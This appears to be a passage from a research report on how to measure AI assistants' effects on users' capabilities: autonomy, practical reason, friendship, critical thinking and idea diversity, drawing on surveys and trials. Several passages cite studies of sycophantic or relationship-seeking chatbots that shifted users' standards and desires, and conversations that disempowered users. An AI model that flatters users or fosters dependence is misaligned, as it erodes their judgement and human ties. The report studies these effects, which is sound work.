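Keeley and colleagues tested whether the score changes when people's lives change, using a trial of exercise for older adults with knee pain. They compared answers from the start of the trial with answers six months later. The average score rose by 0.021 among people whose health-related quality of life had improved and fell by 0.054 among those whose quality of life had worsened. Changes in the score were barely related to changes in arthritis symptoms.

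These changes are small partly because participants began with an average score of 0.89, which left little room to improve. Scores on a short questionnaire about the whole of life also tend to change little when only one part of life changes. Joan's hypothetical rise is four times the average among people whose health improved, so researchers should expect much smaller changes from most assistant users and would need a large trial to detect them. Keeley and colleagues also had no other measure of capability to compare with ICECAP-A, so they could show only that the score responds to health, which is weaker evidence than showing that it responds to capability.

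According to Mitchell and colleagues, the autonomy question came from people's desire to be their own person and "not a liability to others". The ideas behind it include "independence in decision-making", but also privacy and looking after oneself. The question works well for a blind man who can now read his bank letters without asking his brother, but badly for Joan, who no longer has to trouble her accountant. After six months she might well choose "completely independent". Her score would then be 0.9085, and the questionnaire would show no loss.

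A longer questionnaire can separate things that ICECAP-A combines. The economist Paul Anand and his colleagues first looked for evidence of Nussbaum's ten capabilities in the British Household Panel Survey, a large study that followed the same households for years. They found the data incomplete and developed more than 60 indicators of their own (Glasgow Centre for Population Health, 2008). In *The Development of Capability Indicators*, Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009) used these indicators to build a survey of individuals' capabilities. Indicators from many areas of life were linked to life satisfaction, and Anand and colleagues concluded that ordinary social surveys can measure capabilities.

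The link with satisfaction supports the view that people value more than income. But it can't validate the indicators, since Sen and Nussbaum turned to capabilities partly because satisfaction can mislead. The indicators are useful for assessing assistants because they are detailed. With separate questions on practical reason and affiliation, a researcher could see that Joan had gained free time but lost touch with people who used to advise her.

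### Autonomy that allows for delegation

The British government paid for a measure designed specifically for autonomy. *Measuring Inequality* (Burchardt, Evans and Holder, 2010) divides autonomy into three components and identifies what can hinder each. The users in the table are invented.

| Component | Barriers | An assistant user held back by one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Conditioned expectations | It has never occurred to him that he could understand his own tax bill |
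| Active or delegated decision-making | Passivity; coercion | Her manager makes her send the assistant's replies unchanged |
| A wide range of good options | Structural constraints; lack of information, advice or support | He knows which course he wants, but no college near him offers it |

"Conditioned expectations" is their term for what philosophers call adaptive preferences. To show why all three components matter, they describe several women without paid jobs. One has thought it over and wants time for her art, which someone else will support. Another has never considered working because of the norms she grew up with. A third would like to work but her partner forbids it, and a fourth can't find a suitable job. Employment statistics would put all four in the same category, but only the artist has made an autonomous choice.

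For any area of life, Burchardt and colleagues propose a sequence of questions:

1. How good is your situation?
2. Who normally takes the decisions?
3. If it isn't you alone, do your views have equal weight?
4. How important would it be for you to see an improvement?
5. What prevents you from improving things?

In 34 interviews testing draft questions, people interpreted "choice and control" in very different ways. One self-employed man felt free because he had chosen his work, while four others felt obliged to accept any job they were offered. A woman with very little money rated her control highly because "I control the buying if there is the money."

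The interviews also showed that a series of questions can reveal what a single question misses. A man living on about £50 a week called his income perfectly adequate. When asked about specifics, he said that a lack of money sometimes stopped him doing things that mattered to him, and that he would like to go to more social events. Similarly, Joan might say that her paperwork is in excellent order, but hesitate if asked when her next tax payment was due.

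A pilot survey of 1,071 people then tested the questions, though it was too small to describe the population. Answers about decision-making, coercion and the quality of options each formed a usable scale. Answers about self-reflection did not, because people understood the questions too differently. On major household expenses, 8.4% of the sample gave answers that suggested coercion, and 32.1% gave answers that suggested structural constraints. But only about a tenth of people called their situation bad, so most of the 32.1% must have given a milder answer, such as "alright".

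Burchardt and colleagues count delegated decisions as autonomous, which is the most useful feature of their approach for assessing assistants. Without that rule, measured autonomy would fall every time someone handed over a task, so the measure would only track how much people used the assistant. The researchers take the idea partly from the independent living movement, in which disabled people campaigned to control their own support. A disabled person who lets a relative manage her care budget still counts as autonomous, as long as she can be fully involved in decisions and take back control whenever she wishes.

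A user can nearly always take back formal control by closing the app, but she may not be able to make the decision without the assistant. The question about equal weight would not reveal this either. It can identify a wife whose husband overrules her, but an assistant usually does what its user asks, so nearly all users could truthfully answer that their views count. A researcher adapting the sequence would need to ask instead whether the user could decide without the assistant if she wanted to, and then check her answer by testing her without it.

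Burchardt and colleagues look for conditioned expectations in people who have little say, or whose situation is poor, but who don't want it to improve. They also acknowledge that some of these people may simply have chosen to let somebody else decide. *Developing survey measures of inequality of autonomy in the UK*, a 2011 article on the same interviews, concedes that researchers could detect conditioned expectations "only indirectly". The sequence can therefore identify users who deserve a longer conversation, but can't show which of them have lost something.

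### The Relative Autonomy Index

Another way to study delegation is to ask people why they do it. The Relative Autonomy Index, which comes from self-determination theory, does this. Vaz, Alkire and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Autonomy*, asked people how far three descriptions fitted their actions in a given area of life, from 1 ("never true") to 4 ("always true"):

- **External (*E*):** they act to avoid punishment or gain a reward.
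- **Introjected (*I*):** they act to avoid blame, or so that others speak well of them.
- **Autonomous (*A*):** their actions reflect their own values or interests.

The index combines the three answers:

RAI = 3*A* − 2*E* − *I*

The index runs from −9 to 9. A widower who lets an assistant choose his savings account because he would rather spend the time with his grandchildren might answer *A* = 4, *E* = 1 and *I* = 1, and score 12 − 2 − 1 = 9, the maximum. A clerk who uses the same assistant because her manager insists might answer *A* = 2, *E* = 4 and *I* = 3, and score 6 − 8 − 3 = −5. The index therefore distinguishes willing from unwilling delegation, which a count of delegated tasks cannot do.

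Vaz and colleagues applied the index to a survey of 5,500 households in rural Bangladesh, covering thirteen areas of life from choosing crops to family planning. Education was a poor guide to autonomy, with correlations never above 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. Household spending was only a slightly better guide, with correlations averaging 0.16 for men and 0.07 for women. Even people's belief that they could make the decisions in an area had a correlation with autonomy of about 0.1 or less in nearly every case. Being able to decide is evidently different from acting for one's own reasons, so a study of assistants would have to ask about both.

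The weights fitted men better than women. The formula places external and autonomous reasons at opposite ends of a scale, yet in several kinds of economic activity, women who reported more of one also tended to report more of the other. Vaz and colleagues suggest that women may have internalized social norms, or that the question about external reasons mixes coercion with the ordinary need to earn. This mixing would also affect surveys of assistant users. A freelance translator who loves her work and uses an assistant to earn more might answer *A* = 4, *E* = 4 and *I* = 1, which would give her a score of only 3 even though nobody is coercing her.

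The survey also gathered these answers only from people who took part in the relevant decisions. Doing the same with assistant users would leave out anyone who had stopped deciding altogether. And a high score doesn't show that a choice was informed, as with the woman who was confident but relied on a wrong pension figure.

### Adaptive preferences

All these questionnaires rely on people to judge their own lives, and people's standards can change with their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known account of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, because if people stop wanting what they can't have, a policy that satisfies their wants may leave them with very little.

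Elster objected to only some changes of preference. He contrasted the fox, whose preference changes without his awareness, with someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can get, a process he called character planning. He also made an exception for preferences that change through experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and now prefers the city has learned something, and moving her back to the country would not reverse her preference. A preference that reverses whenever the available options do is more likely to be an adaptation.

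Joan's indifference to tax rules could have any of these origins. She may have decided in January that she had better things to do, or found after trying both ways that doing her own paperwork added nothing to her life. Or she may have stopped caring about the rules because she can no longer follow them. Unlike the fox, who could never reach the grapes, Joan could once do her own paperwork. An easier option first drew her away, and her other options shrank only later. She might therefore be expressing a free choice if interviewed in the first month and an adaptation if interviewed a year later, even if she used the same words both times.

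Sen was more concerned with lasting deprivation. He argued that people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems possible. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of the widows said the same, although widows in India tended to be in particularly poor health.

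In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described women in a desert region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider their conditions unhealthy, because they knew no others. Nussbaum concluded that we need to check what people say they want against an independent list of capabilities. She also pointed out that some adaptation is healthy, as when a child gives up the wish to fly like a bird. Her list protects opportunities, so it would not require the widower to choose his own savings account.

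Critics reply that the idea is insulting to the people it describes, because it lets an outsider disregard what a poor woman says about her own life on the grounds that poverty has distorted her judgement. The philosopher Uma Narayan made this objection in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), using the example of women in a Sufi community in Delhi who wore the veil. They resented some of its restrictions but valued the respectability it gave them. Narayan saw them as bargaining under constraint rather than as dupes. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) argued that others too readily dismiss disabled people's reports of good lives as adaptation.

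In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader tries to keep the concept of adaptive preferences without the insulting assumption that people who have them lack autonomy. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is at odds with the person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and there is reason to think they would change it under better conditions, after thinking it through. Khader treats this judgment as a suspicion to discuss with the person, who may be making a sensible trade-off that outsiders overlooked.

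Khader's account is the most suitable for assessing assistants because it sets a high bar for questioning a user's preferences. A preference for not writing one's own letters hardly conflicts with basic flourishing, but a preference for not knowing what one has signed might, particularly for someone who could lose her home over it. The account also requires the researcher to talk to the user again, whereas a researcher relying on Nussbaum's list alone might be tempted to overrule her. But it still needs some idea of basic flourishing, so the argument about who should define one remains.

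### A user who no longer wants to decide alone

Suppose the widower has a neighbour who has also let an assistant run his finances for a year. The widower thought about it first and could take over again tomorrow, while the neighbour drifted into it and could no longer manage his finances himself. Both feel independent, so both choose level 4 for autonomy on ICECAP-A. Both tell Burchardt and colleagues' interviewer that their finances are in very good order, that their views count and that they see no need for improvement. Both score 9 on the Relative Autonomy Index. Their star ratings would not distinguish them either, since Claude users approved of potentially disempowering conversations more often than average.

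Anchoring vignettes are one way to check for shifting standards in self-ratings. People rate themselves and several imaginary characters on the same scale, and researchers then compare each person's self-rating with their ratings of the characters. Political scientists led by Gary King proposed the method in 2004, after surveys in which Chinese respondents claimed more say in government than Mexican respondents did. Comparing respondents with the characters reversed the ranking of the two countries.

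For example, the neighbour could rate from 1 to 10 how much control he has over his money, and how much two characters have over theirs. Ruth reads every statement and asks an assistant to explain the difficult parts. Colin approves whatever the assistant suggests and doesn't know where his savings are.

| | The neighbour himself | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| December | 8 | 9 | 7 |

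He gives himself 8 both times, but he places himself above Ruth in January and between Ruth and Colin in December. His standard has slipped, which his score alone doesn't show. The method works only if people judge themselves and the characters by the same standard, and if everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. Kinghorn and Afentou give some reason to doubt the second condition. When 62 members of the public completed ICECAP-A for the same four imaginary people, their scores varied widely, and they disagreed about what independence meant. Vignettes also can't correct people's mistaken beliefs about themselves. If the neighbour wrongly believes that he reads every statement, he will place himself beside Ruth.

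Researchers could also ask the neighbour in December to rate how things were in January. *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing* used this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic, when adults in three countries completed ICECAP-A for the present and, from memory, for the first lockdown and the time before it. If the neighbour's remembered rating differs from the one he gave in January, either his standard or his memory has changed. A remembered score is therefore a poor substitute for one collected in January.

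Testing the two men without the assistant would distinguish them more directly, especially if each first predicted how well he would do. The widower might predict that he could compare three accounts correctly and then do so. If the neighbour made the same prediction and failed, his belief that he could take over at any time would be false, and his choice to keep delegating would be less informed than he thought.

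Relatives may notice changes that the user misses, such as a father who no longer mentions his pension. But Kinghorn and Afentou found that some people answered from the imagined person's point of view, while others gave their own factual assessment. They also cite a Dutch study of nursing homes in which staff and families agreed little about residents' capability. Staff may have compared each resident with the others, and families with the person they used to know. A daughter's report about the neighbour would therefore be most useful if the researcher asked for specific changes she had seen, such as an unpaid bill, instead of a score.

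These checks can show that the neighbour's standards have slipped or that he can't do what he thinks he can, but not that his wish to delegate is an adaptation, because he might have the same wish if he were fully capable. Elster's point about reversal and Khader's about better conditions suggest teaching him to manage one account, letting him run it for a month, and then asking whether he wants to hand it back. If he does, his preference looks like his own. If he would rather keep it, he probably stopped wanting to decide because he no longer could.

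## Which capabilities are hardest to measure

Researchers could learn a good deal about the neighbour by teaching him to run a savings account and seeing whether he hands it back. It is hard to think of a similar exercise for friendship, or for the ability to question a custom. Four questions help to explain why some capabilities are so much harder to measure than others:

1. Can anyone observe the capability while the person isn't using it? An examiner can test a man's reading on a day when he has no wish to read, but it is harder to find out whether his friends would take him in after a fire.
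2. Is there a standard of success apart from the person's own view? A tax return can be wrong even if its author is happy with it. Nobody can mark a decision to leave a marriage in the same way.
3. Can researchers trace a change to the assistant? They can randomly assign people to use one for a month, but hardly for ten years.
4. Does the effect show in one person? Some effects appear only when researchers compare many people.

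The table applies these questions to Nussbaum's ten capabilities and to Doyal and Gough's two levels of autonomy. The ratings are this report's own, and another assessor could reasonably disagree with several of them. The rows run from easiest to hardest to measure, where each "partly" adds one point of difficulty and each "no" adds two.

| Capability | Visible when unused? | Outside standard? | Traceable to the assistant? | Shows in one person? | Main reason |
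|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily health | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | A doctor can examine anyone, but health changes slowly and for many reasons |
| Autonomy of agency | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | A test can check a user's beliefs, but not whether her aims suit her |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Arithmetic has right answers and imagination doesn't; only a group can have a variety of ideas |
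| Emotions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Trials can track fear or attachment, but mostly through what people report |
| Bodily integrity | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Safety from assault depends mainly on other people and the law |
| Play | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only the player knows whether it was fun |
| Life | Yes | Yes | No | No | Few people die during a trial, and one death reveals little about risk |
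| Other species | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Assistants have little to do with it, so any effect would be tiny |
| Control over one's environment | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Institutions decide most of it, and people share political influence |
| Affiliation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Contacts are easier to count than closeness, and every friendship involves a second person |
| Practical reason | No | No | Partly | Yes | Asking someone to reflect starts the reflection, and nobody else can mark the result |
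| Critical autonomy | No | Partly | No | No | People seldom try to change a rule, and rarely do it alone |

The order of neighbouring rows could easily change, and the kind of difficulty matters more than the total. Life scores as badly as affiliation, but health records covering millions of people would largely solve the problem of measuring it. Practical reason lacks an outside standard to measure it against, and adding participants would not provide one.

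Practical reason and autonomy of agency are far apart in the table, although Gough considers them close. Autonomy of agency includes understanding one's society and having opportunities in it, which an examiner can check. Nussbaum's practical reason is mainly about forming a conception of the good, which is harder to check. The parts of autonomy of agency that concern a person's aims are just as hard to measure.

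### Practical reason

Suppose a nurse talks to an assistant for several weeks, then leaves nursing and opens a bakery. A researcher could test whether she understood the lease and had realistic figures for the first year. But whether the decision reflected her own values has no definitive answer to check against, so researchers usually look for regret, consistency with what she said before, or her later approval.

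Regret is ambiguous because Ines might regret a decision that was entirely her own, for instance if the price of flour doubled. A lack of regret also proves little, since most of the Claude users who acted on conspiracy theories expressed none.

If Ines had talked about baking for years, her choice would look more like her own. But people sometimes repeat an ambition long after it has stopped meaning much to them, and someone who changes her mind on learning what hours bakers work is reasoning well. Assistants may also affect how people describe their values. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that users take on a language model's ways of speaking as part of their own. Ines might then explain herself in phrases the assistant gave her, and her account would match the transcripts. This would not prove that the values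 were not her own, because, as Cuffari and colleagues also point out, people always make sense of things partly through what others have said.

Using an assistant can change what people want, which is a problem for later approval, the most tempting of the three. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to the warmer versions finished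 the month about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Across the trial, 23% of participants became sadder about their conversations ending while liking the AI less.

In this trial, participants' enjoyment of the conversations fell as their desire for them grew, so asking whether they wanted to continue would have been a poor way to find out whether the conversations were good for them. Growing desire isn't always a warning sign on its own, since a month of good novels can also leave a reader wanting more. A researcher who asks only for approval at the end would miss the fall in enjoyment.

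Outsiders are not obviously better judges. *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* (Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall, 2018) describes an experiment in which American students read about a devout Christian who felt homosexual impulses and repressed them. Conservative students thought his true self lay in his Christian principles, while liberal students thought it lay in his impulses. A panel judging whether Ines was "really" a nurse or a baker might disagree in a similar way. An AI model that rated her transcripts would give more uniform answers, but they could all share the same bias.

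Researchers could instead ask people whether they want to have the desires they have. Gram and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, and give the example of a woman who wants to please her abusive husband but also wants to stop being someone who pleases. An assistant user might similarly want to be told what to do and wish that she didn't. Asking would reveal conflicts that the user recognises, but if she reports none, the assistant may still have influenced both her desires and how she feels about them.

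According to Gough, Nussbaum thinks people's judgements are more reliable when others respect them as equals and they are free from intimidation, able to learn about the world and not in desperate need. She also observes that women who return to a traditional life, for example by wearing the veil again, rarely insist that all women should have to. A researcher could similarly ask the widower whether he would sign away his right to choose a savings account. He might refuse, even if he would gladly never choose one again. If someone would happily sign that right away, the researcher should interview them for longer.

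Researchers can at least check whether Ines can give reasons, name an alternative she rejected and say what would change her mind. That would test whether she reasons about her life, though not whether her conclusions are her own. The interview might also prompt her to think about things she would otherwise ignore. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by interviewing a random half of participants at the start and all of them at the end.

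### Affiliation

Most trials of how chatbots affect people's social lives measure loneliness, which psychologists often define as the gap between the company a person wants and the company they get. Suppose a man wants to see friends five evenings a week and sees them three. A year later, he wants three evenings and gets two. The gap has shrunk from two evenings to one, so by this definition he is less lonely, even though he sees his friends less.

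An assistant that is good company could make someone feel less lonely while weakening the relationships they rely on. Suppose a man used to ring his sister on bad evenings and now talks to an assistant instead. Those evenings may be easier, but his sister gets used to not hearing from him, and when his boiler bursts in January he has one fewer person to stay with. In capability terms, he has lost some of his ability to turn to others for help, and a loneliness questionnaire would miss this loss because it would record only that he feels better.

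*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial on loneliness and social contact. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two styles of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. However, everyone used a chatbot, so both changes might have happened anyway, for example because of holidays or the time of year.

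In a study by Fang and colleagues, people who spent longer with a chatbot each day ended up lonelier and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had been at the start. The study did not assign how long people talked, though, so something like a breakup could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy. People assigned to discuss personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Measuring only one of these outcomes would have given a misleading picture of how the personal conversations affected people.

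Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions of their model had no detectable effect on people's social health compared with the colder ones. Their measure of social health combined a loneliness questionnaire with one about social connections, because answers to the two were correlated. This is normal statistical practice, but the combined measure is unsuitable for detecting the pattern in the example of the man and his sister. If his loneliness and his connections fell by similar amounts, the changes would roughly cancel out.

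More recent studies use better comparisons. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Chatbots can still provide short-term relief. In a week-long experiment described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell over the week in the control group.

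In the most informative trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw other people in person more often, by 0.18. Time spent working did not differ significantly between the groups. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group.

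About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Yet when they could no longer ask ChatGPT, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Joan's calls to her accountant likewise had a practical purpose but kept a relationship going. Someone reading her transcripts would find nothing about friendship and might conclude that the assistant had no effect on it.

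The effects were small, and participants knew which group they were in. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which could have distorted the comparison. Giving up an assistant may also differ from never having had one, because the novelty might prompt people to see their friends. Still, the trial is good evidence that practical use can displace some human contact. The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older accounts, but did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day.

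Trials lasting a few weeks can't show what happens to a friendship over years, and longer studies haven't been able to assign people at random. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. Because the survey measured all three at the same time, it is unclear which came first. According to 404 Media, another study followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that heavier chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. PsyPost describes research in which people who felt emotionally isolated used chatbots more for company four months later,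 and those who increased their use then tended to feel even more isolated.

Satisfaction with friends is no more reliable a measure than loneliness. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic chatbot seem to have become less satisfied with their social lives partly because the chatbot changed their standard of comparison. People with a neutral chatbot felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic one. Their friends may have been as understanding as before and only seemed worse compared with a chatbot that always agreed.

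A better question is how many people the user could turn to. The Lubben scale, a short questionnaire, asks how many relatives and friends a person feels able to call on for help, which is close to a question about capability. Using this scale, Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose by about 0.10 standard deviations when people gave up AI. The man with the burst boiler might still name his sister out of habit, so a researcher could, with his permission, ask her too.

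### Critical autonomy

Doyal and Gough define critical autonomy as the ability to question and help change the rules of one's culture, and they use political freedom as a proxy for it instead of measuring how critically people think. Political freedom is a sensible proxy for comparing countries but useless for assessing an AI assistant, because two neighbours in Oslo have the same political freedom whether or not they use one. Even if an assistant made one of them far better or worse at questioning rules, a trial using this proxy would find no effect on the political part of the score.

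Researchers could test some of the underlying skills directly. They might ask Tomas to choose a local rule, explain whom it benefits, describe how another country handles the same matter and make the best case for keeping the rule. Comparing his answers with and without the assistant would show how much he could do himself. But an examiner who disliked the rule might mark his criticism too generously, and Tomas could earn a high mark without being able to persuade anyone to change it.

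Changing a rule usually takes a group, and a group's power is not the sum of its members' abilities. Gram and colleagues give the example of a policy that reserves 1% of civil service jobs for local women. Each woman gains a chance of a job, but women as a group gain hardly any power in government. An AI assistant could also help individuals while weakening the group. Suppose it helps each of forty tenants to negotiate a small rent reduction privately. All forty are better off, but they may no longer see a reason to attend the meeting where they would have challenged the landlord's system of charges. A study that assessed each tenant separately would record the forty gains but miss any loss of collective power.

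Conversely, an assistant might help one resident organise a meeting that changes the rule for everybody, including people who have never used AI. Comparing users with non-users would miss this benefit too, because both groups would receive it. Researchers would need to compare whole buildings or towns to detect either effect.

### When people's ideas become more alike

People need to come across alternatives to a custom to question it, and they may come across fewer if everyone consults similar assistants. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for signs of this by collecting 50 answers from each language model to each of 100 open-ended questions and measuring how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.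 Answers from different models were also similar. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to the same question are bound to resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Even among pairs of answers that addressed the same question but expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so sharing a question doesn't explain all of their similarity. Neither team collected answers from people, so we can't tell whether the models are less varied than a human crowd. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They do not dispute that some answers dominate, and 80.5% of the metaphors they collected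 from 15 newer models included a river.

Both studies concern what models write, but a user might read about the river and think of something better. Experiments with people are more relevant, and several have found that AI assistance makes their work more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes one by Doshi and Hauser, in which readers judged individual AI-assisted stories more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, who combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. The loss was larger when the task restricted what people could suggest.

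An invented example shows why no single user need notice. A council asks ten residents what to do with a closed library, and they make ten different proposals. The next year it asks about a closed school. This time all ten residents use an assistant, and seven of them propose a café while the other three each propose something different. Every proposal is better costed and better written than the same person's proposal the year before. To measure the variety, we can use a statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to metaphors, the effective number of ideas:

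effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of proposals that contain idea *i*. Ten equally common ideas give an effective number of 10. Four ideas with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an effective number of about 2.6. A researcher who assessed the residents one at a time would record ten improvements. The council loses because it has fewer ideas to choose from, and so does anyone who would have liked a proposal that nobody made.

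*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that individual work was better but variety declined as more people used the same AI agent. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites modelling which suggests that a way of using AI can spread because it suits each writer, even while it reduces the variety that groups need. Users have little reason to stop, and their satisfaction ratings would rise even as variety declined.

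The work on collective diversity also found that more varied agents, combined with closer interaction between person and AI, helped preserve variety. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people searched widely for ideas while AI quickly improved the promising ones, and groups of people and AI did better than groups combining two different AI models. If a town's residents each argued with the assistant before writing to the council, their proposals might be both varied and good.

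The variety of people's metaphors and stories is only distantly related to their critical autonomy. People could write similar stories and still disagree about whether women should wear the veil or who should pay for care. Agreement can also be an improvement. If ten users give up ten different mistakes about how a vaccine works, their beliefs become less varied and their choices better informed. A measure of variety would therefore be most useful for questions without a right answer, such as what a town should do with an empty building.

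Researchers would again need to assign whole groups, such as schools or towns, to use assistants or not. Comparing users and non-users within one town would underestimate any effect, because the non-users read letters and hear arguments from neighbours who use assistants. Finding towns where few people use AI is already difficult, and it will get harder.

### Options nobody takes up

Even for the easier capabilities in the table, a log of what users do leaves out most of what they could do. Gram and colleagues distinguish forward-looking measures, which cover the options a person has now, from backward-looking measures, which cover the motives behind her past choices. A behaviour log is backward-looking and often leaves out even the motives. Gram and colleagues describe a newly married woman in Nepal who would like to finish her degree but worries about having enough time for a child, and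 whose husband proposes that she give up her studies. If she agrees, a record of her days will show a mother at home, whether she could return to university next year or never.

An assistant's log doesn't show which options a user really had, even when the assistant lists them. If it offers Nadia five ways to deal with her landlord and she chooses one, the log shows that it mentioned the other four, but not whether they would have worked or whether it left out a sixth. Tomas can now contest a tax decision, but the log doesn't show this gain because he has had no reason to contest one. It also doesn't show that Joan has lost her accountant, because she has stopped trying to call.

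Researchers can learn about unused options by removing the one that people normally choose. The deactivation trial did this for a different purpose. Participants who asked their families for recipes showed that they still had someone to ask. If Joan gave up her assistant for two weeks in tax season, she and the researcher would discover that her accountant had no room for her. But two weeks would reveal only the options she needed during that time, and Nadia could hardly risk the experiment while facing an eviction notice.

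Researchers can sometimes check whether a user has an option by asking the person or organisation that would provide it. They could ask the accountant whether he would take Joan back, or ask the hardship fund whether someone with Nadia's papers would qualify. This takes time, so they would have to check a sample. They might list thirty things that matter to people in Joan's position, pick six at random and investigate whether she could really do each of them. Six answers would be a rough guide to Joan's own options, but across several hundred users they could give a fair estimate of how many options people had gained or lost.

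## Combining the measurements into a verdict

After testing several hundred users' skills, asking about their lives and checking a sample of their options, researchers still have to decide what to compare these users with, and then what to conclude when one capability has risen and another has fallen. Until they do, they can't say whether the assistant has helped.

### The choice of comparison

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin (2026) describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by roughly the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups and did not fall in the other two. Researchers who compared GPT-3 only with YouTube would have concluded that chatbots relieve loneliness, while those who compared it only with strangers would have found no difference.

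The results for knowledge are similar. People who explored crime rates or vaccine safety with early versions of ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did no better than people who used a search engine. Chatbots sometimes did worse than text written by scientific bodies.

The choice can reverse a result. Suppose people who use an assistant score 62 out of 100 when asked to explain their pension options.

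| Comparison | Score without the assistant | Apparent effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 50 | +12 |
| A search engine | 62 | 0 |
| A human adviser | 70 | −8 |
| What these people would otherwise have done | 55.6 | +6.4 |

The last row assumes that 60% of them would have done nothing, 30% would have searched and 10% would have seen an adviser, which gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 62 + 0.1 × 70 = 55.6. The average effect is a gain, but for people like Joan, who would have rung an accountant, the effect is −8.

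Tappin argues that the last row is the right comparison for learning what chatbots do to individuals and society. That seems correct, but a council choosing whether to fund an assistant or an advice centre needs the third row. The last row is also the hardest to fill in. Researchers can ask people to keep diaries of what they do instead, but the alternatives change as AI spreads. For example, the friend someone would have called may now be talking to a chatbot, and Joan's accountant has already given away her place.

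The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. It bans manipulative systems that cause significant harm by leading people to decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin could find nothing in the Act or its guidelines about what "otherwise" means.

### Drop-out and near-universal use

Randomly assigning access to an assistant makes the groups alike at the start, but they may diverge if different kinds of people leave. Suppose a year-long trial had drop-out as uneven as the trial that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI, losing 26% of the comparison group and 14% of the assistant users, and a fifth of those remaining in each group could not explain a letter they had sent. The groups would look equal. But if all the missing assistant users would have failed and all the missing comparison members would have passed, the true failure rates would be 31% for assistant users and 15% for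 the comparison group. If the reverse were true, they would be 17% and 41%. Researchers should therefore pay people to return for the final test even if they have stopped using the assistant, and analyse everyone in their original group.

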